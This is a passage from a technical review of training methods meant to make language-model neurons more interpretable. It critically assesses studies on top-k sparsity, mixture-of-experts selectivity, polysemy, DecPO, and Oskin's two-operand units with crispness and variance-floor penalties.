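A top-k rule enforces competition more strictly, because only the k most active units contribute to the output. *Training for Interpretability*, an essay by a single researcher, compares this rule with L1 and decorrelation penalties in a six-layer transformer with about 30 million parameters. Each version trained for 50,000 steps on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. The versions differed only in the penalty or rule used.

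The researcher sorted the contexts in which neurons are active into semantic categories and measured the entropy of each neuron's activation across them, counting neurons with higher entropy as more polysemantic. For comparison, another penalty acted on this entropy directly. The researcher also took 20 random neurons from each version and judged whether each was monosemantic by looking at the ten examples that activated it most strongly.

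| Training | Perplexity | Change in polysemanticity | Monosemantic neurons in the hand check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.8 | – | 5 of 20 |
| Decorrelation, λ = 0.01 | About 21.3 | +15% | 4 of 20 |
| L1, λ = 0.001 | About 22.8 | −5% | Not reported |
| Entropy penalty, λ = 0.001 | About 20.3 | −20% | 7 of 20 |
| Top-k, 10% of units active | 20.5 | −30% | 9 of 20 |

The decorrelation penalty reduced correlation between neurons by about 40%, but the neurons became more polysemantic. The example of the sum and difference units suggests that this can happen.

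The L1 penalty had the worst trade-off between perplexity and the entropy score. It cut the share of neurons active on each input from about 85% to about 60%, but it raised perplexity by three points for a 5% improvement in the entropy score. The researcher concluded that the penalty mostly weakened neurons' activations without making the neurons more selective. Top-k doesn't penalise the size of an activation, so a neuron among the top k can be as strongly active as the task requires.

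The top-k result could be due to dead neurons, since about 35% of the neurons were never active on the validation text. If these neurons were included in the average with an entropy of zero, they alone could lower it by roughly a third. The hand check is some evidence against this explanation, because a dead neuron has no activating examples to judge, but the sample is very small. If neurons in the two models were equally likely to be monosemantic, a gap at least as large as 9 against 5 would still arise about a third of the time. The gap between decorrelation and ordinary training is a single neuron.

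The researcher also trained sparse autoencoders on the finished models. For the top-k model, the autoencoder needed fewer active features but reconstructed the activations less accurately. One possible reason is that a layer with few active neurons can still store several features in each combination of those neurons.

The entropy penalty has a different weakness, because the researcher judged it by the same quantity it was meant to lower. It mainly produced neurons for broad categories rather than specific concepts. At λ = 0.1, the model largely stopped working and its polysemanticity rose.

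The essay gives one figure for each setting and no range across random starts, so it isn't clear how much of any difference is due to chance. Chance can matter, since three of Oskin's eight transformers failed even though all eight were trained with the same recipe. A single small model also cannot show how often decorrelation makes neurons more polysemantic, or by how much.

### Experts chosen by a router

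Many of the largest language models already contain a top-k rule, though their developers adopted it to save computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer consists of N smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for every token, and only the k with the highest scores run:

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight. The experts, each a group of neurons, compete to be active, but the neurons inside a chosen expert don't compete with one another.

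Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested whether this makes neurons more monosemantic. They compared 12 models on 58 concepts from grammar, code, LaTeX (a typesetting language) and natural language. For each concept, they found the k neurons (k here is not the number of experts) whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. If a single neuron identifies the concept as well as 64 neurons do, the concept probably has its own neuron.

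In the expert models, one neuron was often almost enough for the classifier, but in ordinary dense models one neuron did much worse and the classifier needed more of them. The advantage was larger when the router chose a smaller share of the experts. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25% of them, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. Size alone does not explain the difference, because OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about a billion parameters per token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many.

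But the test gave the expert models some advantages. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, so the router had already done part of the sorting. They started with equal numbers of tokens with and without each concept, but routing can upset that balance. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of real cases found. If 95% of an expert's tokens were nouns, a classifier that always answered "noun" would score 0.97 without using any neuron.

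They also reported the best result for each concept across all layers and, in the expert models, across all experts. A model with 16 layers of 64 experts would have 1,024 chances at a good result, compared with 32 for a dense model with 32 layers. This could raise the expert models' scores even if their typical neuron were no better.

An experiment by inneratom-ai supports the concern about sorting. In two expert models, neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens that the router sent them, but they looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the same tokens instead. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore came from looking at a narrower set of tokens. In addition, Cammarata found dense and expert models about equally readable.

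The sorting is still useful for editing a model, because changing a neuron in one expert directly affects only the tokens routed to that expert. Herbst and colleagues suggest treating the whole expert as the unit of interpretation. They found experts with narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Removing one of these experts would be a less precise edit than removing a neuron, but the effects might be easier to predict.

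### One word with several meanings

Scores of polysemanticity can also mislead because a word can have several meanings. A neuron that is active on "bank" in stories about money and in stories about rivers appears to mix two unrelated concepts, but it may simply detect the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how often this happens by comparing activations for four kinds of word pair:

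| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money) | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | "bank" (money) and "lender" | "bank" (money) and an unrelated word |

Ait Hou and Hwa tested nine models, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, on 407 ambiguous words. In every model, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively. To put this gap on a common scale, they divided it by the difference between the top left and bottom right values in the table, which gave 0.45 for LLaMA-2-70B. In GPT-2, the scaled gap fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones, presumably because later layers have used the context to determine which meaning applies.

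They then looked at neurons in GPT-2 that standard scores flag as polysemantic. On text with ambiguous words, about 57% of the input pairs that activated such a neuron shared a word. Correcting for word detectors left most of the flagged neurons labeled polysemantic. It removed the label from 6.5% of them in one layer and 10.4% on average across layers. These estimates are cautious because the correction covers only the 50 clearest detectors for each word.

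The same error could affect the TinyStories scores. A neuron for the word "bark" would be active in contexts about dogs and about trees, so its entropy would be high even though it detects only one word. A training rule could therefore change the average score by changing how many neurons detect words, without separating any unrelated concepts. Adding units to a network may not remove such neurons. In sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2, 18 to 32% of the active features in each layer did not distinguish the meanings of a word, and the share was nearly the same in an autoencoder with four times as many features.

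For reading a network, "the word *bank*" is a perfectly good label. For editing one, the distinction between a word and its meaning matters more. Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of selected neurons in GPT-2 with their averages and measured how perplexity changed on sentences with each of a word's two meanings:

| Neurons ablated (142 in each group) | Change for meaning A | Change for meaning B |
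|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Active on the word in both meanings | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Removing the neurons for meaning B clearly worsened the model's predictions for that meaning and hardly affected those for meaning A. The result for meaning A is less convincing because removing random neurons changed perplexity by a similar amount in the opposite direction.

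They also tried ROME, a method that edits the weights of a feed-forward layer to change a model's output about a subject. They aimed to change the model's prediction for one meaning of a word without changing its prediction for the other. Restricting the edit to neurons that distinguish the two meanings raised the selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540, while restricting it to neurons that respond to both lowered the score to 0.512. The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.002) but small, so most of the unwanted effect on the other meaning must have another cause.

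## Decorrelation during preference tuning, and whether monosemantic neurons help

Researchers disagree about whether monosemantic neurons make a network less capable. If they do, any penalty that encourages them would also reduce capability. Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, argue that such neurons hold large models back, and train networks to rely on them less. Yan and colleagues (2024) argue the reverse, and use a decorrelation penalty to encourage monosemantic neurons while training language models on human preferences.

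### Suppressing monosemantic neurons

In Pythia, a family of open language models, switching off a neuron for French text raised the loss on French text more in the model with 70 million parameters than in the one with 6.9 billion. Wang and colleagues took this as a hint that larger models depend less on monosemantic neurons, and proposed that this is partly why they perform better. But a larger model may have several monosemantic neurons for French, in which case losing one would matter less.

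To find monosemantic neurons during training, without labelled concepts, they score each activation a by its distance from the neuron's average:

φ(a) = (a − ā)² / S²

Here ā and S² are the mean and variance of the neuron's earlier activations. The score is based on the idea that a monosemantic neuron is rarely active, but is far from its average when it is. The score does not measure what the activating inputs have in common. If a neuron's activation is 1 on a share p of inputs and 0 on the rest, its score when active is (1 − p)/p. A neuron for comparative adjectives that is active on 5% of inputs scores 19. A neuron that is active on 2% of inputs, half of them Korean text and half HTTP requests, scores 49, so the polysemantic neuron is rated as more monosemantic.

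Wang and colleagues' method, Reversed Deactivation, replaces the highest-scoring activation with the neuron's average, so that later layers must get the information elsewhere. Suppose a neuron for cats has an average activation of 1, and its activation a is 7 on a picture of a cat. Later layers receive 1 instead of 7, which makes the prediction worse, so training pushes the value they receive back up. If the replacement were computed as a − 6, with the 6 held fixed, this push would raise a from 7 to 8 and strengthen the neuron. Wang and colleagues instead compute it as −a + 8, with the 8 held fixed, so later layers still receive 1 but the same push lowers a to 6.

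They applied the method while fine-tuning BERT (a language model from 2018), three sizes of the image classifier Swin, and a model that forecasts rain. The basic version suppresses one neuron at a time, and the tuned version uses the best of 25 combinations of settings.

| Network | Measure | Original | Without the reversal | Basic version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Average score on language tests | 79.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
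| Swin, 28 million parameters | Accuracy | 80.9% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Swin, 50 million | Accuracy | 83.2% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Swin, 88 million | Accuracy | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| Rain forecasting | Error (lower is better) | 1003.41 | 1003.40 | 1003.25 | 998.81 |

The gains are small, and two of the language tests account for nearly two thirds of BERT's gain. The results without the reversal are a bigger problem for the theory, because that version should strengthen monosemantic neurons, yet it did as well as the basic version on two of the three image classifiers and slightly improved BERT. Some of the benefit may therefore come from hiding information from later layers during training, as dropout does.

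Wang and colleagues also measured the score φ after one training step on the largest Swin model. It fell by 0.013% on average, compared with 0.003% in ordinary training, and rose by 0.044% in the version without the reversal. They attribute the small changes to the low learning rate. They measured only a single step, so the result doesn't show how monosemantic the finished networks were.

### The follow-up on Pythia

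Wang and colleagues expected larger gains from suppressing these neurons throughout pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Learning Towards Emergence*, using Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained for a tenth of the usual number of steps. Reversed Deactivation made the models worse at every size. They attribute this to the method's assumption that a neuron's activation is useful, which is often untrue early in training. They replaced the method with a penalty on log (a − ā)², applied to the highest-scoring 2% of neurons in two middle layers. The table gives average accuracy on three question-answering tests, with no worked examples in the prompt.

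| Parameters | Ordinary training | Dropout | Reversed Deactivation | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 46.7% | 46.5% | 39.3% | 47.8% |
| 410 million | 52.1% | 53.0% | 48.3% | 53.0% |
| 2.8 billion | 56.4% | 56.9% | 54.4% | 57.5% |

The new penalty beat ordinary training by about one point at each size, but only tied with dropout at 410 million parameters. One of the three tests, ARC-Challenge, has four options per question, and every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. On the easier questions from the same collection, where the models did much better than guessing, the penalty lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons, including a drop from 52.2% to 50.4% for the largest model. The 2025 paper suggests that monosemantic neurons work like rote memory, which helps with easy questions and hinders reasoning on hard ones. The below-chance ARC-Challenge scores are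 poor evidence that these neurons hinder reasoning on hard questions.

The penalty lowered φ, especially in the larger models. This is expected because the penalty acts on the numerator of φ, and it does not show that the neurons came to represent more concepts. The researchers also tested φ against labelled text. The ten neurons that best identified a category, such as a human language or a programming language, generally scored much higher on that category than on other text. So monosemantic neurons tend to have high scores, but a high score is less reliable evidence that a neuron is monosemantic. Among the highest-scoring 1% of activations in the smallest model, 5% occurred outside the neuron's strongest category when the categories were human languages, and 67% did when they were programming languages.

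With the same labels, they found that φ falls as models grow from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and concluded that larger models are more polysemantic. But φ could also fall because neurons in larger models respond to narrower concepts. A neuron for French cookery would be inactive in most French passages, so its average score on French would be low even if it responded to nothing else. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), who introduced these labelled texts in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found that larger models on average represent a feature with a sparser set of neurons, although this varied between features.

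### DecPO

Yan and colleagues deny that there is any consistent relation between monosemanticity and size. They relied on a formula from Gurnee and colleagues for n mutually exclusive features arranged in a circle:

b‖w‖ = cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1)

Here b is a neuron's bias and w is its read row, and a lower value is supposed to indicate more features. By this measure, GPT-2 medium was less monosemantic than the larger GPT-2 models, but the even larger GPT-Neo was less monosemantic than all of them.

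The formula probably does not measure monosemanticity. For n = 5 it gives −0.45, the same bias that filtered out interference in the toy networks' pentagon, where each output responds to one feature. A low value may therefore mean that the features in a neuron's input interfere with one another, rather than that the neuron responds to several concepts.

Their main evidence comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people prefer. DPO minimises −log σ(β(r₊ − r₋)), where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, β is a constant, and r₊ and r₋ are the logarithms of the factors by which training has changed the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, and comparing both probabilities with their values under the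 original model discourages large departures from that model.

After DPO, the bias measure rose in the earlier layers of three GPT-2 models and fell in the later ones. Llama models have no biases, so Yan and colleagues used their other measure, one minus the cosine similarity between inputs, which also rose after DPO. They concluded that preference tuning makes a model more monosemantic, and that encouraging this change should improve the result. Their method, DecPO, adds their decorrelation penalty for one layer, weighted at 0.0001, to the DPO loss.

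They tested it on three datasets. In the first, the model had to continue an offensive sentence without being toxic, and a refusal counted as a failure. In the second, it had to offer a positive thought about a given situation. The third was meant to reduce sycophancy and rewarded answers that did not match the views in a user's profile. GPT-3.5 judged whether each response met the criterion. The table includes DPO with an L1 penalty for comparison.

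| Model | Dataset | DPO | DPO with L1 | DecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Toxicity | 44.0% | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| | Positive thoughts | 45.6% | 47.8% | 53.3% |
| | Sycophancy | 11.1% | 13.3% | 22.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Toxicity | 30.0% | 28.0% | 43.0% |
| | Positive thoughts | 69.5% | 62.8% | 75.8% |
| | Sycophancy | 68.0% | 67.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Toxicity | 56.0% | 58.0% | 57.0% |
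| | Positive thoughts | 78.3% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| | Sycophancy | 13.3% | 11.1% | 17.8% |

DecPO beat DPO in all nine comparisons, by 7.5 points on average, while the L1 penalty helped in five and hurt in four. DecPO's gains here are better evidence of improved performance than the small differences on Pythia, but some test sets seem to have been tiny. Most sycophancy scores are multiples of 1/45, so the rise from 11.1% to 22.2% was probably a difference of five answers. Results also depended heavily on which layer had the penalty, and ordinary DPO has no such setting to tune. The best layers were in the middle of the model for toxicity and near the start for positive thoughts.

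Yan and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced overfitting. With few training pairs, DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between r₊ and r₋, often by exploiting superficial features of the answers. They argue that decorrelation makes the model learn more varied features. DecPO widened the gap on both training pairs and new pairs, so it did not work simply by limiting the gap. Their explanation does not require monosemantic neurons. The DeCov penalty also reduced overfitting in image classifiers, though nobody showed that it separated concepts.

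### What the measures can detect

Rotating the units does not change the cosine between two inputs' activations. In the earlier example with two concepts, suppose one input has only the first concept and another has only the second. If each concept has its own unit, the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both units mix the concepts, the activations are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The cosine is zero in both cases, so a measure based on it cannot distinguish a monosemantic layer from a polysemantic one, even when computed exactly.

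Yan and colleagues justify the measure with a derivation for a linear model, Z = WX, in which each column of X is an input. They borrow the overlap between weight vectors from the work on toy networks, assume that WᵀW is a diagonal matrix D and that XᵀX = I, and write

ZᵀZ = XᵀWᵀWX = D

The middle expression equals XᵀDX, which may differ from D. If D has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and X is a rotation by 45 degrees, then XᵀX = I, but XᵀDX has 2.5 on the diagonal and 1.5 off it. The step holds for every X with XᵀX = I only if D is a multiple of the identity, which means the feature vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Even then, ZᵀZ compares inputs rather than units.

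For the Llama models, they also measured only part of each activation. Like the Qwen neurons described earlier, a Llama neuron computes Swish(g · z) × (u · z), but they used only u · z and treated Swish(g · z) as a matter of scale. When g · z is strongly negative, however, Swish(g · z) is close to zero, so the neuron contributes almost nothing no matter how large u · z is.

Yan and colleagues cite a rise in the variance across the dimensions of the layer's output as evidence that DecPO makes activations sparser. Variance is a poor measure of sparsity, because the activations (0, 0, 0, 1) have a variance of 0.19, while (1, −1, 1, −1), with every unit active, has a variance of 1. They also list the words that the most prominent units promote in a model trained with DecPO. In the last layer these words are clearly related, such as "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked", but without the same list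 for a model trained with DPO alone, we can't tell whether the penalty is responsible.

Both performance results could hold in the same network because the two groups use such different measures. Rotating the units so that each concept spread over many of them would generally lower the peaks in φ that Wang and colleagues suppress, but would not change the cosines that Yan and colleagues use. Neither group compared the number of concepts per neuron with and without its penalty. Their experiments are evidence that both penalties can improve performance, but not that a change in monosemanticity was the reason.

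### Later tests

Yan and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that DPO makes a model less toxic by reducing the activations of a few toxic neurons, which would fit the idea that DPO sharpens individual neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that finding in four language models by setting selected neurons to their average post-DPO activations and leaving the rest unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, but changing the 256 most toxic neurons lowered it only to 0.488. Across the four models, the most toxic neurons accounted for 2.5 to 24% of the effect. Most of the change came from small shifts across all the neurons, with about half the neurons moving away from toxicity and half toward it.

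*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) scores a neuron by how strongly its weights single out a few words from the whole vocabulary. The score has some support in Llama-2-7B, where the median neuron already known to represent one concept scored higher than 90% of random neurons from the same layers. Applying this score before and after DecPO would be a more direct test than comparing inputs.

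In *Beyond Interpretability*, which shares an author with Yan and colleagues' paper, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that a non-negativity constraint improved image classification when most training labels were wrong, but not when they were correct. They trained classifiers on frozen features, either ordinary ones or ones that the constraint had made sparser and more specific to a class. With correct labels on 100 classes of photographs, accuracy was 66.8% for the ordinary features and 66.7% for the constrained ones. When 90% of the training labels were wrong, accuracy was 34.4% for the ordinary features and 48.1% for the constrained ones. The constraint changes both sparsity and monosemanticity, so either could be responsible for the gain.

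They also similarly constrained the updates while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat. On film reviews, accuracy rose from 92.8% with ordinary fine-tuning to 94.8%, and the average score for unsafe responses fell from 7.9 to 3.5. On a dataset of general instructions, both results barely changed. For the language model, they measured how many activations were zero, but not what the neurons represented.

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) measured neurons directly in small networks with one hidden layer. The inputs came from 25 clusters, and the output depended on a different input direction in each cluster. Without any penalty, many neurons specialised in one cluster. About 10% of active neurons in ReLU networks, and about 42% in networks with a gated version of ReLU, specialised in this way and also got more than half of their activation energy (mean squared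 activation) from their cluster. As the number of clusters grew, the networks needed less data than methods that learn a single set of directions for all inputs, and the gated networks needed the least. This shows that specialised neurons can help, but on data that suits them unusually well, because the clusters are far apart and each has its own rule.

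## A transformer trained with both penalties: what happens to its units and wiring

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin trained a language model from scratch with both sparsity and decorrelation penalties, then examined its performance, its units, and the connections between them. The model is about the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 125 million parameters. Oskin trained it on a single pass through OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Its hidden units work differently from those of an ordinary transformer, and several of the results depend on how they work.

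### Units that combine two detectors

A feed-forward unit in this model has two read rows, w₁ and w₂, and computes two numbers from the incoming vector z:

A = σ(w₁ · z) and B = σ(w₂ · z)

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the DPO loss, called the sigmoid, so A and B lie between 0 and 1. Oskin calls them operands. The unit combines them into two outputs, each with its own write column:

"A and B" = A × B

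"A and not B" = A × (1 − B)

Suppose A detects comparatives and B detects negation. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the outputs are 0.18 and 0.72, so the unit mainly contributes the output for a comparative without a negation. The values in the attention heads go through the same two operations.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) borrowed the idea from systems that answer queries such as "X and Y but not Z" over databases of facts. An ordinary activation has no fixed maximum, so no particular number represents the absence of a feature. If an activation B lies between 0 and 1, the absence of its feature can be represented by 1 − B.

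Such a unit needs as many weights as two ordinary ones but gives later layers less to use. Its two outputs always add up to A, so they carry one feature and one product instead of two separate features. Oskin suspects this is why the first model with such units did worse than a conventional model on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. The model with these units scored 78.8% and the conventional model 80.7%, although their perplexities were almost the same (19.11 and 19.00).

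A unit can use just one of its two operands. If B stays at 0.5, both outputs equal A/2 and the unit behaves like an ordinary one with a single read row. In three variants of that first model, between 43% and 49% of the units had an operand that hardly varied.

### Sparsity, crispness and the test for a selective unit

Two penalties act on each operand separately. Writing v for the value of an operand, they are

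sparsity = 0.001 × Σ v

crispness = 0.003 × Σ v(1 − v)

The sparsity penalty is the L1 penalty described earlier, and it pushes every operand toward 0. The crispness penalty pushes each operand toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Before weighting, the crispness penalty is 0.25 for an operand of 0.5, 0.09 for 0.9, and zero for 0 or 1.

Oskin calls an operand selective if, on text held back from training, more than half of its values lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and its variance is at least 0.003. An operand that meets only the first condition counts as constant, and the rest are fuzzy.

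An operand that is fully on for a share p of tokens and off for the rest has a variance of p(1 − p). It therefore passes if it is on for at least 0.3% of tokens, and a perfect detector of something rarer would count as constant. An operand that is 0.2 on a tenth of tokens and 0 on the rest also passes, with a variance of 0.0036, although it never comes close to being fully on. Neither condition tests whether an operand has a single meaning, so a selective operand may still be polysemantic. For example, an operand that is on for both Korean text and HTTP requests passes as easily as one that is on for Korean text alone.

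In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin compared the penalties in a model where these units made up a quarter of each feed-forward layer. The other units used GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU.

| Penalty on the feed-forward units | Values within 0.1 of 0 or 1 | Values above 0.9 | Selective operands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.9% | 1% |
| Sparsity, applied to the outputs | 51% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Sparsity and crispness, applied to the operands | 95% | 3.5% | 13% |
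| Crispness alone, applied to the operands | 91% | 32.7% | 25% |

Penalising the outputs barely improved the operands, which are the parts a person would want to name. Adding the sparsity penalty to the crispness penalty left few operands on. Making operands sparser affects a product more than a single value. If A and B are independent and each is on for 10% of tokens, "A and B" is on for 1%, and halving both rates reduces that to 0.25%. When the new units made up half of each layer, the combined penalties gave slightly more selective operands than crispness alone (15% against 11%), but again far fewer values above 0.9.

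Attention heads that use a single sigmoid value responded differently to the penalties than heads that use a product. When every head used a single sigmoid value, 59% of the values were selective with both penalties, 44% with sparsity alone and 46% with crispness alone. Oskin concludes that the right combination of penalties depends on the operation a unit performs.

### Why the crispness penalty can kill a working unit

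Even without a sparsity penalty, crispness can leave many operands constant. The reason is visible in the average of the penalty over many inputs. If μ is the operand's average value, then by the definition of variance E[v²] = μ² + variance, and so

E[v(1 − v)] = E[v] − E[v²] = μ − μ² − variance = μ(1 − μ) − variance

Four operands on four inputs show what this means:

| Operand | Values | μ(1 − μ) | Variance | Average penalty |
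|---|---|---|---|---|
| On half the time | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always on | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Less decisive detector | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Stuck in the middle | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first operand distinguishes between inputs, and the second is dead and carries no information about them, yet both have the lowest possible penalty. The third is a useful detector but has a higher penalty than the dead operand.

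Oskin describes the penalty as minimising variance, which is slightly misleading because variance has a minus sign in the formula. At a fixed average, the penalty is lowest when the variance is highest. However, the penalty also falls when the average moves to 0 or 1, and an operand whose average is exactly 0 or 1 cannot vary at all.

The crispness penalty is especially likely to erase an operand that starts out weak. Suppose the operand is 0.4 on Korean text and 0.2 on everything else. Both values are below 0.5, so the penalty pushes both toward 0, and the difference between them disappears unless the task loss is strong enough to preserve it. Recovery is then slow because the slope of the sigmoid, v(1 − v), is 0.25 at the midpoint but only about 0.01 when v is 0.01 or 0.99. The weights of an operand near either end therefore receive about a twenty-fifth of the training signal they would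 receive at the midpoint.

Oskin observed this collapse in a model whose feed-forward layers consisted entirely of two-operand units. With the crispness penalty on the feed-forward operands, only 2% of them were selective. The model also did worse on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, usually from information several sentences back. Its perplexity on those words was 240, compared with 153 without the penalty on feed-forward operands. The share of selective operands in attention also fell, from 27% to 20%, presumably because attention heads read from the same residual stream as the feed-forward layers.

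### A floor under the variance

The remedy is a third penalty, which an operand incurs only when its variance is too low:

floor penalty = 0.003 × average of max(0, 1 − variance / 0.003), taken over all operands

Before weighting, the penalty is 1 for a constant operand, 0.5 for an operand with a variance of 0.0015, and zero for one with a variance of 0.003 or more. An operand that is fully on for 1% of tokens therefore incurs no penalty, whereas a minimum on the average value could have forced it to be on more often. The variance floor has to be in place from the start of training because dead operands recover so slowly.

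With the floor in both kinds of layer, the share of selective feed-forward operands rose from 2 to 25%, and LAMBADA perplexity fell from 240 to 144. BLiMP accuracy rose from 78.2 to 81.9%. Oskin also tried the floor in one kind of layer at a time:

| Layers with the floor | Selective feed-forward operands | Selective attention operands | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 20% | 23.2 |
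| Feed-forward only | 23% | 34% | About 20.4 |
| Attention only | 8% | 49% | About 20.4 |
| Both | 25% | 45% | 20.1 |

Each floor alone restored most of the lost performance, but it mainly revived constant operands in the layers it was applied to. A model can therefore have good perplexity even when most of the operands in half its layers are constant.

The rise in selective operands is partly a result of the design, because the floor and the test use the same threshold of 0.003. The essay on TinyStories had a similar problem with its entropy penalty. The improvement in perplexity is better evidence that the revived operands are useful, since the floor doesn't reward prediction.

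### A learned mix of unit types

Layers made entirely of two-operand units are also hard to train. Oskin found that the first such model diverged within about 16,000 of 272,687 steps, and therefore kept three quarters of each layer as ordinary GELU units. In the later model, each unit instead has a learned number α between 0 and 1 that sets its own mixture:

output = α × (two-operand result) + (1 − α) × GELU

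Every α starts at about 0.9. A further penalty, proportional to (1 − α) times the length of the unit's write column, makes the GELU part costly. Oskin trained four versions with different weights on this penalty:

| Weight of the penalty on GELU | Average α | Units with α above 0.9 | LAMBADA accuracy | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0% | 22.3% | 79.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.2% | 24.9% | 81.0% |
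| 0.01 | 0.68 | 9.2% | 23.7% | 80.8% |
| Rising from 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.81 | 19.7% | 23.2% | 80.9% |

In the last version, 78% of the feed-forward operands were selective and 11% were constant. In attention, 50% of the operands were selective, most of them in the later layers. Oskin then added decorrelation to this model.

In the version without the penalty, the average α dropped from 0.9 to 0.51 and no unit stayed above 0.9, so the task loss alone moved the units about halfway to GELU. Oskin concludes that training favors the legible operations because no unit in any version became purely GELU, but this drop suggests otherwise. Even in the last version, only a fifth of the units were nearly pure. The 78% covers the operands A and B but not the GELU part that most units still add to their output.

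Selective units don't always have a recognisable name, either. Oskin looked at which tokens each feed-forward unit promotes and found a nameable category for 38.7% of units. Applying a learned correction to each layer, which translates its vectors into the form used at the output, raised this to 65.3%. The remaining third had no clear name with or without the correction.

The two-operand design may not be the reason these units are readable. In a follow-up from September 2026, Oskin tested how well a unit's read row identifies the tokens that activate it most, with 0% meaning no better than chance:

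| Type of unit | Eight strongest tokens | 256 strongest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 58.9% | −9.5% |
| Sigmoid, one operand | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Sigmoid, two operands | 78.8% | 82.8% |

Units with one operand did as well as units with two. GELU units did worse because a larger sum gives a smaller activation when the sum is below about −0.75, as about 60% of the sums in the trained model were. The crispness penalty made little difference. About 65% of one-operand units trained with it, and 67% of those trained without it, responded to a narrower set of tokens than nearly all random directions did.

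### Many copies of the same operation

Before adding decorrelation, Oskin checked whether individual units performed the model's "and" operations. Removing the "A and B" output of any one unit barely changed the loss, but removing all of these outputs raised it by 0.65. Either many units computed the same thing, so removing one had little effect, or each operation was spread over many units.

To tell these apart, Oskin replaced all the "A and B" outputs in a layer with an approximation built from a limited number of directions. If the units were copies of a few operations, a few directions should be enough. In the first layer, four directions restored 95% of the effect, and there were roughly 180 units for each distinct operation. In two of the last three layers, restoring the effect took about 256 directions, and no single unit reproduced the important operations.

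Simple token properties still had dedicated units in those later layers. One unit detected line breaks perfectly (AUC 1.00), and another detected digits (AUC 0.97). The operations that Oskin found spread over many units were more abstract, such as one for clause boundaries that involved 21 units.

Copies of a concept make it harder to edit, because changing one leaves the others in place. They are also strongly correlated with each other, so a decorrelation penalty should act on them directly.

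### Why decorrelation discourages sharing

The penalty is the mean squared correlation given at the start, computed over the operands. It uses a separate correlation matrix for each block of the network, so it compares operands within a block but not between blocks. It affects connections even though it doesn't measure them, because units that share an input tend to be active together.

Suppose an earlier unit detects royalty and has activation R. Two later units both use it, and each also has a source of its own, E₁ or E₂. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the later activations be the sums R + E₁ and R + E₂, with all three sources independent and var(E₁) = var(E₂) = var(E). The covariance of the two sums is var(R), so their correlation is

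var(R) / (var(R) + var(E))

If the variances are equal, the correlation is 0.5 and the pair adds 0.25 to the sum of squared correlations. Training can remove this contribution by disconnecting one of the two units from R. That unit then has to receive any information it needs about royalty from another source. Exact copies have a correlation of 1, so they add more to the sum than any other kind of pair.

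Units that share a building block aren't always correlated, though. Suppose one unit detects kings and another detects queens, and both use the royalty unit. If 10% of tokens are about royalty, half of them about kings and half about queens, the two detectors have a correlation of only −0.05. The decorrelation penalty hardly affects this kind of sharing and acts mainly on units that use the same building block at the same time.

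### The decorrelation sweep

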